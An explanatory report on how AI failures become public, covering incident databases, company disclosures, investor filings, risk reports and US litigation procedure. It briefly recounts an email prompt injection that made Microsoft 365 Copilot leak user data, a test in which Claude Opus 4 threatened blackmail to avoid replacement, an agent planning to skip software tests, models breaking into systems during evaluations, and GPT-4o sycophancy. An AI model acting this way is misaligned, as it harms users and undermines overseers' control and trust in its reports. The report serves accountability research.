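# Lawsuits, leaks and journalism as sources of evidence on AI failures

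## How does an AI failure become public knowledge?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, score job applicants, match faces for the police and answer questions. When one fails, the organisation that built or ran it usually holds the best evidence of what went wrong. Few laws require the organisation to make that evidence public, so outsiders piece together what happened from company statements, court records, regulators' notices, insiders, news reports and independent research.

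### Incidents, near misses and failures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. "Failure" is broader and covers harm to people, serious malfunctions, and dangerous behaviour that a developer finds while training or testing a model, even if nobody outside the laboratory was at risk.

Organisations that catalogue incidents define them differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue run by a US non-profit, counts near misses as incidents. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does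 not, because its built-in safeguard worked.

In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for harm that has happened. It uses "AI hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to such harm. That category is very wide and can include cases where nothing has failed. On 1 December 2026, for example, the hazards in the monitor (AIM) included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could destroy up to $500 trillion of asset values.

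Failures in laboratory tests are the hardest to classify. Atherton and McGregor exclude errors that stay within testing by default. The OECD's monitor, by contrast, counted a test as an incident when OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network in Britain, and grouped it in one entry with real attacks on the Canadian government. The AI Incident Database (AIID) does include some test failures that had effects outside the test. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models reportedly compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

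Nobody has settled on one definition of an AI incident, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI and what counts as harm. Aviation has clear definitions, as the AI Incident Database notes in explaining its own criteria, while computer scientists and philosophers still argue about what AI is. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe disagreements over the type, severity and reversibility of harm, and over whether to include effects on society that no single person can feel. Some researchers prefer the term "AI accidents", which leaves out deliberate misuse, while others would include any algorithmic behaviour that provokes anxiety.

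How broadly an incident is defined also depends on the purpose of the definition. A catalogue meant for learning can include a doubtful case with little harm. A legal definition determines who must file a report and who has broken the law by not filing one, so legislators have a reason to keep it narrow. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) criticise the European Union's definition of "serious incident" for excluding many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

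### The routes to publicity

News of a failure can reach the public by six main routes:

- Voluntary disclosure, in which a company publishes a failure although no law, court or reporter compels it to. OpenAI explained in 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, an episode that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recount.
- Mandated disclosure, in which a statute or regulator requires the company to report, either to an authority or to the public. The robotaxi company Zoox issued a recall after one of its vehicles reportedly drove into a smoke-obscured fire scene in June 2026, and US law obliges manufacturers to notify the road-safety regulator of safety recalls.
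- Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. Families who have sued chatbot companies over a relative's suicide can use it to demand conversation logs and internal safety records.
- Whistleblowers and leaks. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public, as Frances Haugen did in 2021 when she gave US regulators and the *Wall Street Journal* Facebook's internal research on its ranking algorithms. A leak is internal information that someone passes out without permission, usually anonymously.
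- Journalism. Reporters in Kosovo covered a run of apparently AI-generated political videos that, as Atherton found when he went back through the local press, had drawn little or no attention abroad.
- Detection by victims or outside researchers. The security team Aim Labs found that an email carrying hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give up sensitive user data.

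A disclosure is involuntary when a failure comes out through a lawsuit, an insider, a journalist or an outside researcher, and the company did not choose to publish it. These routes can overlap, since a leaker normally needs a journalist. A lawsuit can make an allegation public on the day the plaintiff files it, long before discovery begins. Failures can also come out through freedom-of-information requests, public inquiries and data breaches, which Influence (2021), a British public-relations magazine, lists alongside hackers and litigation.

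### Who noticed, who published, who confirmed, who explained

Asking where we learned of an AI failure means asking four questions: who noticed it, who published the first account of it (the first revelation), who confirmed that it had happened, and who, if anyone, explained its cause.

In an invented case, a chain of clinics uses an AI assistant to suggest doses of a blood thinner. A pharmacist notices that the doses look too high and mentions it to a friend, who calls the local newspaper, which runs the story. The health regulator then inspects the clinics' records and confirms that fourteen patients received overdoses. Two years later, discovery in a lawsuit by one of the patients turns up the developer's change log, which shows that after an update, the assistant had been reading weights in pounds as if they were kilograms.

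The pharmacist noticed the overdoses, the newspaper reported them, the regulator confirmed them, and their cause came out in the lawsuit. Any of the four is a correct answer to where the public learned about the overdoses, but it would be wrong to credit the lawsuit with exposing them or the newspaper with finding their cause. Arguments about whether litigation or journalism "reveals" AI failures often go wrong because each side can be talking about a different role.

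One party may also fill several roles, or a role may stay empty. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone reading its replies could notice this, but Ezell and colleagues report that the explanation came from xAI itself. The company said that a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, had directed Grok to answer a political topic in a particular way. For many other failures, outsiders never have more than an allegation. In late 2026, parents in eight US states sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools harm pupils' education. The OECD monitor already lists this allegation as an incident.

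### The three main databases

An incident database is a public catalogue of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. Researchers counting AI failures nearly always start from one of three such databases.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, began with web searches. Its early collectors searched Google for key words, opened promising links on the first three pages of results, and left out anything hypothetical or harmless. Anyone can now submit a report, and an editor then checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

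A story can pass the test and still be false. Atherton and McGregor say that the AI Incident Database records public allegations and does not adjudicate them, which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The database also depends heavily on one person. Its *About* page credits Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents, against 93 for the next named contributor. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 entries, including a cluster from Kosovo that appeared because Atherton had decided to look there. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

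The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now an open resource, independent of government and industry. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, credits independent researchers with developing the repository, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes its curation as manual. Members of the public can submit cases through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, and reviewers check them against a user guide. The repository covers controversies as well as incidents, so its criteria differ from the AIID's. A public dispute over a secretive system can qualify, and AIAAIC says on the form that it is particularly interested in cases where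 opacity contributed to a backlash.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) does its routine work without human curators. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles on the same subject into "events". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way. If most articles point to a different label from the event's own, the event takes that label. Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the title and summary and assign the harm category. The OECD gives two figures for how many events remain after this filtering, about 10 a day and about 30 a day, without reconciling them.

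The three methods produce catalogues of very different sizes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, drew 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues removed OECD entries without actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The OECD's total in December 2026, which included hazards, was about 19,500. Readers need to know what each figure counts before they can interpret it.

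All three databases depend on the press. The OECD's monitor is designed to take in only news, although the organisation plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions. The AIID's editors prefer a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure to a newspaper article, but somebody has to make such a document public and an editor has to hear of it, which usually happens through news coverage. Companies have no general duty to report incidents publicly, and by Allmendinger and colleagues' count they report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Even where European law requires a report on a high-risk system, the report goes to an authority, not to the public. The databases therefore reflect the press's habits, including its preference for sudden and dramatic events.

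Incident databases are also poor at recording how a failure became public. The four core fields of an AIID entry name the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system, but no core field records who noticed the failure or which outlet published first. Editors base a new entry on the best accessible document, which may not be the earliest. The OECD's monitor is worse at following a failure over time, because it attaches articles to an event for four days and later coverage is likely to show up as a separate event. In the invented clinic case, the newspaper story and the lawsuit's explanation two years later could easily become two incidents. Anyone who wants to know how a failure was first revealed has to check the sources case by case.

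### What outsiders lack

News reports are reasonably good at establishing that something happened. They are much worse at establishing why, and the reason is mostly access.

Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigator would need to examine failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. They sort causes into three groups: how the developer built and trained the system, the conditions in which it was working, and errors in how it read the situation or acted. If an agent sends a user's private files to a stranger, it may have visited a web page with hidden instructions, the developer may have done too little to filter what it reads, or the user may have given it access to files it never needed. These causes look the same from outside, but the first calls for blocking the page, the second for better filtering and the third for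 tighter permissions.

Telling different kinds of AI failure apart requires the activity log, which records the prompts, the pages the agent opened, the commands it sent to its tools, and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). During one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. Someone who saw only the finished work might not have noticed the cheating. Public databases seldom contain these logs, because companies contribute voluntarily, if at all, and the logs can expose users' private information or the developer's secrets.

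Internal tests and earlier warnings are missing for similar reasons. They matter because they can show whether the company already knew about a malfunction and left it in place. When New Mexico sued xAI in late 2026 over sexual images of children that Grok allegedly generated, the state claimed that the company had ignored repeated warnings. Outsiders can check that the images exist, but they largely need the company's internal records to establish what it knew and when.

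The gaps show up in the databases. Paeth and colleagues describe crash reports about the same car model that contain no distinguishing technical detail, so investigators lump together accidents that may have had different causes. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it remains unclear when the faulty components entered the process. Annotators using one classification scheme for the AIID mark each technical cause as either "known" or "potential". When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

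Even full access to a company's records would not explain every failure. OpenAI had all the records of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, yet it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem. Some evidence is also gone before anyone asks for it, because the operator never logged the inputs and outputs or someone destroyed the logs.

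## How much do AI companies reveal on their own?

The public would learn of a failure most simply if the company published what went wrong. Researchers have tried to count how often this happens. The largest count uses the reports that US-listed companies file for their investors, which few people read for safety news.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable for misleading statements. No SEC rule specifically requires them to report AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues used the filings to check whether companies whose AI systems had caused harm ever told investors that such harm was possible.

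For their 9,001 incidents, they collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed at least one of the systems involved. About 7,300 of these were "current reports", which companies file between their regular annual and quarterly reports. They excluded three quarters of the incidents because no company registered with the SEC was involved, and a few hundred more because filings were missing. That left 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after the incident.

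A filing written before an incident cannot mention it, so the researchers matched incidents to filings by kind of harm. They used the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which include discrimination, loss of privacy and false information. A language model assigned these types to incidents and to passages in the filings, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 from each group.

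Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had listed "harmful content" among possible AI problems in its previous annual report, so the incident counts as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. In its filings, Alphabet had never mentioned harm to the wider supply of information, so this one counts as missed.

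In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the event. In another 845, it disclosed the risk type both before and after. It added the risk type to its disclosures afterwards in only 99 cases and removed it in seven.

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, meaning cases where a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They disclosed it for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power.

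Even the 67% overstates how much companies disclose, because a vague sentence counts as a match. In a sample of 94 matched incidents, almost half of the matching passages described the harm only in general terms. Tesla is the most specific of the large companies. It had warned investors that its cars had been in fatal accidents and that it expected more. It had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta.

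Companies' disclosures missed 61% of system failures in 2016–19 but 19% in 2024–26. Their filings mostly track the reputation of AI in general, and companies do not seem to have learned to disclose more from their own accidents. Of the 972 recorded occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, nearly all came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the past year.

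Meta's filings from early 2026 are a good example of how little an incident changes what a company discloses. In January, the company told investors that its AI projects "may introduce" new vulnerabilities. From 17 April, hackers tricked its AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. In its quarterly report of 30 April, Meta changed the phrase to "have introduced", but the relevant passage did not mention the hack.

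Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, got a similar result by a different method. They took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 21 listed US companies and read each company's filings for the following twelve months. Four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company mentioned a legal consequence without identifying the incident behind it. The two studies draw on overlapping lists of incidents, so the second is only a partial check on the first, but their agreement makes it unlikely that a coding error explains the low rate.

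### What the 1.7% does not mean

For several reasons, the figure does not mean that companies conceal 98% of their failures.

The count covers only securities filings. It leaves out apologies in blog posts, faults described in a model's documentation and answers to reporters' questions, though these are also disclosures. When Snapchat's chatbot My AI posted a strange image to its own story in August 2023, Snap confirmed a software glitch. Allmendinger and colleagues still classify the incident by Snap's filings, where the company added a general warning about AI products two months later.

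The count also leaves out private companies, including some of the most important developers. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks high. The results therefore mostly describe Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, which together account for 76% of the matched incidents. They may not describe young AI laboratories well.

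Companies can usually leave an AI failure out of a filing lawfully, too. Investors need to know what could affect the value of their shares, and one misleading image in Google Search will not affect the value of Alphabet's shares. Both teams state that a missing disclosure is not evidence of a breach.

The most serious limitation is that both studies take their incidents from databases that rely on the press, so they include only failures the public already knew about. The studies can measure how often companies acknowledged those failures to investors, but not how often companies disclosed failures nobody else knew about, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether AI companies are open.

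### Who speaks first

A better question here is who told the public first. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan et al., 2025) comes closest to answering it. The study covers 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024 that the AIAAIC Repository had labelled as privacy or ethics issues. Two researchers coded the "disclosure source" of each incident, defined as the party that initially reported or revealed it to the public.

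| Who disclosed the incident | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations using the AI system | 4 | 2% |
| Large holders of data, such as social media platforms | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
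| Security researchers ("white-hat" hackers) | 2 | 1% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

The numbers add up to more than 202 because some incidents had several sources. Developers were the source for six.

That number is low partly because of the sample. In 78 of the incidents, someone used AI to impersonate people or to make fake or non-consensual images. The maker of an image generator may never hear that a pupil used it against a classmate, so it is unfair to count its silence as concealment. A fairer comparison uses the 67 incidents for which the researchers held developers or their partners responsible. Even if all six developer disclosures came from that group, the share would be 9%.

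The researchers coded each "disclosure source" from AIAAIC's summaries, which may list a famous newspaper as the source of a story that began on a local forum. They also put courts in the same category as police and regulators, so the table doesn't show how many failures came out through lawsuits, let alone through discovery. The low figure for whistleblowers may be specific to privacy and ethics cases, where victims can often see the harm for themselves.

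*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looks at what companies do after a failure becomes public. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer officially acknowledges an incident. By March 2025, 48 of the database's 962 incidents had such a report. Among incidents added since the tagging began, the share was 5.8%. The true rate is probably higher, because editors can tag only the reports that people submit.

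Richards and colleagues did not find that companies respond more when everyone knows who is responsible. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few official responses or none. The researchers also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI received fuller answers than individual users did, for example a formal investigation where a user might get a blog post.

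None of these counts covers every route by which failures become public. A count that did would need a random sample from all three incident databases and a second sample from companies' own publications, because a failure that a company announces but no newspaper reports may never enter a database. It would also have to include private developers. For each failure, researchers would look for the earliest dated public document and record separately who noticed, published, confirmed and explained the failure. They would have to distinguish an allegation in a newly filed lawsuit from a document that came out in discovery two years later, and say when they could not find the first source.

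Tracing how failures became public would be tedious, but it wouldn't require access to secret information. We would learn more about how this happens from a few hundred carefully traced cases than from the thousands of incidents now in the databases. We would still learn nothing about failures that never became public.

### What companies publish without being asked

The securities studies make AI companies look almost silent, yet the leading developers publish a great deal about what can go wrong with their models. Most of it appears in four kinds of document:

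- System cards, which a developer releases with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found.
- Risk reports, which set out a company's argument about how dangerous its current models are.
- Misuse reports, which describe criminals and others whom the company caught using its models.
- Accounts of faulty releases, which explain what went wrong with a product and how the company fixed it.

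System cards contain some of the most alarming findings in the field. In its card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic described a test set in an invented office. The model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Since no victim had complained and no journalist had the story, outsiders would probably not have learned of the test without the card.

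Misuse reports can be the first public account of a crime. In August 2025 Anthropic described how a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In 2026 developers also published accounts of their own agents breaking into outside systems.

Risk reports are a newer form of disclosure. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read the unredacted draft. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic has since published such reports regularly.

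In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind. He judged that Anthropic's August 2026 report revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it rather alarming. His approval depended on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of any voluntary report have to make the same assumption and can seldom check it.

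These documents are becoming less clearly voluntary. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish some of this material. But the law sets only a minimum, and it did not require any company to report the blackmail scenario or the extortion case.

### Two disclosures by OpenAI

Companies' accounts of harm to ordinary users have come about differently from their published test results. Two of OpenAI's best-known disclosures of such harm in 2025 came after outsiders had warned about the problem.

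On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a behavior AI researchers call sycophancy. Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising absurd plans. OpenAI withdrew the update and published a short account on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Users revealed the failure, and OpenAI then confirmed it and gave the best available, though incomplete, explanation of the cause.

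OpenAI's longer account included details that users could not have discovered. The company admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. Evidence that a company overrode an early warning normally comes out through an insider or a lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed this without a request from a court or regulator, although it could no longer keep the failure itself from the public.

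On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week. Nobody outside the company could have produced the estimate, because it required access to the conversations.

By then OpenAI was under legal and regulatory pressure. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. In September the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered OpenAI and other companies to explain how they assess the effects of their chatbots on children. This timing does not prove that the lawsuit led to the estimate, since OpenAI may have been working on such measurements anyway. But it would be wrong to say that the company released the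 number without outside pressure.

The estimate is also weaker evidence of failure than the headlines suggested. A person in crisis who writes to a chatbot has not necessarily been harmed by it, and some may have been helped. How the model answered matters more. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI presented this as progress, which it was, but it was also admitting that the model the public had been using until then fell short in almost a quarter of these conversations.

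### How accurate are the companies' own accounts?

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company publishes with what it knows. Anthropic's risk reports are an exception, because the company has let METR read private versions and publish its opinion of them.

METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports were mixed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places. In another report, from early 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) found that the February version did not adequately support this conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public text.

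The clearest test of how much a company reveals on its own came in November 2026 and concerned the speed of research at Anthropic. Research speed is not itself a failure, but it matters here because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research and METR could compare the public claim with the private one.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have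 told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the public sentence was literally consistent with the company's central estimate. But Anthropic was wrong to leave out its doubts. It knew that it might have crossed its own threshold, yet told the public that it had not. Readers of the August report could not have known about those doubts or how close the call was.

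In a later companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define and check. The news coverage was less careful about that limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

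Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is respectable, but the public cannot test it. METR could at least say that the redactions existed and describe roughly what they covered.

Five days after the review, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had now met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not say that its current models had been observed to cross the threshold. It therefore came to agree with METR about where it stood, without accepting that the August report had been wrong. The choice of document is also telling, because a misleading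 statement to investors carries legal liability.

One disputed sentence in a long report is not evidence that the company is generally dishonest, and few companies have allowed a comparison of this kind. But this company had invited an outside reader, knew the reader would publish, and had the chance to choose its words. Accounts that nobody checks are unlikely to be more accurate than this one.

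### Why some failures come out and others do not

Economists have an argument for expecting companies to disclose almost everything. Suppose that every developer has measured how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, that customers know this, and that publishing the result costs nothing. The developer with the lowest error rate will publish it. Customers then assume that the silent developers are worse, so the second best publishes to show that it is better than the rest. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

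Chincholikar and Chawla point out that this does not always happen in practice, because disclosure can give away secrets and damage a company's reputation, and because managers have their own reasons to delay bad news. A more basic problem with AI is that customers usually do not know that a particular failure has occurred, so they cannot draw any conclusion from a company's silence about it.

Companies have much more to lose from disclosing some kinds of failure than others. They risk little by disclosing a failure found in a laboratory test, because there is no victim to sue, they choose when to publish, and a frightening result can show that their testers are thorough and their model is powerful. Misuse reports also carry little risk, because the wrongdoer is someone else and the company appears as the one who caught them. After a botched release that millions of people have seen, a company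 gains very little by staying silent, while a good explanation may win back some trust.

Companies have much more to lose by admitting an injury to an identifiable person. A company's statement may become evidence against it, and the details may be private. A company that has settled with the family, or hopes to, has little reason to publish an analysis of what its system did. Saying nothing is safer, because the law generally doesn't require the company to tell the public.

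Companies are more likely to mention a harm in securities filings if it can cost them money. A company can get into trouble for hiding a large loss from investors, but it runs no such risk by failing to tell the public how somebody was hurt. Chincholikar and Chawla found that the few incidents companies did report to investors were mostly tied to money or to formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its robotaxi unit Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that more severe harm led to more disclosure, but they had only seven disclosures to study and could easily have missed a link.

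For the same reason, the largest companies can disclose the least. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, injuring workers. Amazon did not disclose this type of risk to investors before or after the accident. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single accident may be too small to matter to shareholders in a company of Amazon's size. They also find that companies failed to disclose the relevant type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents, and note that US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

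Companies face the least pressure to disclose harms that are spread across society. If a search engine takes readers away from independent newspapers, or fake videos make voters distrust real ones, millions of people are each harmed a little, but hardly anyone has grounds to sue. The company has no resulting costs to explain to investors and no particular victim whose complaint it has to answer.

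## How does a lawsuit turn internal company records into public evidence?

Companies say the least about injuries to identifiable people, but those people can sue. A lawsuit lets them force the company to hand over internal records, which reporters and researchers cannot do. However, the records go to the plaintiff's lawyers, and most never become public.

### From complaint to trial

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant allegedly did. Anyone can usually read it soon after filing. The plaintiff has not yet seen the company's files, so the complaint draws on personal experience, saved conversations, news reports and inference. Lawyers often mark the inferences with the phrase "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff thinks something is true but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

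Some cases go no further in public. Many consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause, which requires the customer to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If the judge enforces the clause, the rest of the case is private. The company can also file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if the allegations were true. The judge rules on this motion without weighing evidence. The public can read the arguments and the ruling, but a case that ends at this stage usually reveals nothing from inside the company.

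A company's duty to preserve evidence begins once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be before a complaint is filed. It must then stop routinely deleting relevant records. Outsiders seldom hear about this step unless the two sides argue over missing evidence.

In discovery, each side requests documents from the other, which in an AI case might include test results, staff messages and logs of users' conversations. The requests must be relevant and proportionate to the case, and a company can withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath in depositions, which take place outside the courtroom.

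The public sees almost none of the evidence exchanged in discovery. For decades the rules required lawyers to file it with the court, where anyone could read it, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019). Rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s let the two sides exchange it privately. Before handing over sensitive records, a company normally asks for a protective order limiting who may see them. Plaintiffs often agree, because a fight over secrecy would delay the documents they need.

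Company records start to become public when one side files them with the court as exhibits to a motion. The most important of these motions is for summary judgment, in which a party asks the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial because the essential facts are not in dispute. Lawyers have to show their best evidence to win or defeat it. In their *Testimony* to Congress, the Reuters reporters Levine and Girion (2019) said that unless a case goes to trial, the public seldom sees discovery material except through such filings. Either side can still ask the judge to seal the exhibits or for permission to black out passages.

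At a trial, lawyers show documents and question witnesses in open court, but few cases get that far. Most cases that survive the early motions settle, and a settlement normally leaves sealed filings sealed and unfiled documents with the lawyers.

### Two tests for secrecy

A judge may issue a protective order for "good cause". The company has to show that disclosure would cause annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense. The test is lenient because discovery collects much private material that has little to do with the case.

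A protective order can also keep a danger secret. In Stanford Law School's *New Data on an Old Problem* (2024), the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom describes how Ken and Beth Melton lost their daughter in a General Motors car with a faulty ignition switch. The Meltons learned damning information about the defect in discovery and wanted to warn other drivers, but the protective order forbade it. A former chief counsel of the US road-safety regulator said that the order had "stymied" the agency as well.

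Once a party files a document to influence the judge's decision, a much stricter test for secrecy applies, because the public has a general right to see court records. According to *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026), whoever wants secrecy must normally show a compelling reason. Even when both sides want the seal, the judge must weigh that reason against the public's interest, go through the material document by document, prefer blacking out passages to sealing a whole filing, and explain the decision on the record. The judge may seal material to protect trade secrets, medical records or children's privacy, but not to protect a company's reputation.

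The rules for sealing court records vary by court. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires "the most compelling reasons" for sealing, but it presumes less public access to papers from a discovery dispute than to papers from a summary judgment motion. The appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama applies a standard close to "good cause" to certain filed documents.

Either party can ask the judge to unseal a record, and so can an interested outsider, such as a news organisation, a researcher or a campaign group. The outsider asks to intervene in the case for that limited purpose, and the party that wants secrecy still has to justify it. Reuters asked to intervene in 2019, after badly prepared filings exposed part of the sealed evidence about Merck's baldness drug Propecia.

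Outsiders rarely oppose requests to seal court records. The law professor Elizabeth Rowe, whose work Engstrom and colleagues summarise, found that they intervened to do so in fewer than 0.3% of the federal cases with a motion to seal in 2023. The public therefore mostly depends on the judge to protect its access, since the company wants secrecy and the plaintiff is focused on winning the case.

### An example: the *New York Times* against OpenAI and Microsoft

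The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products. The case concerns copyright, but a federal suit over a dangerous chatbot would follow much the same procedure.

The newspaper's complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles, so the public could see some of the *Times*'s evidence at once. The companies' records took far longer to become public. By late 2024 the two sides were exchanging documents under a protective order, and the newspaper also used it to keep material confidential. When OpenAI (2024) asked in December to file part of a brief under seal, it said that the *Times* had marked the underlying documents as protected and that OpenAI itself did not want anything sealed. The *Times* then had five business days to give its reasons for sealing the material. In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed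 some claims but let the central ones go ahead.

Meanwhile the *Times* and other publishers, whose suits the court had joined to this one, had learned that OpenAI was deleting some of ChatGPT's output logs. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, ordered the company to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. A ChatGPT user tried to intervene, calling the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected the request in her *Order* of 20 June, partly because the lawsuit was not about users' privacy. She added that she had told OpenAI to keep the logs, not to disclose them.

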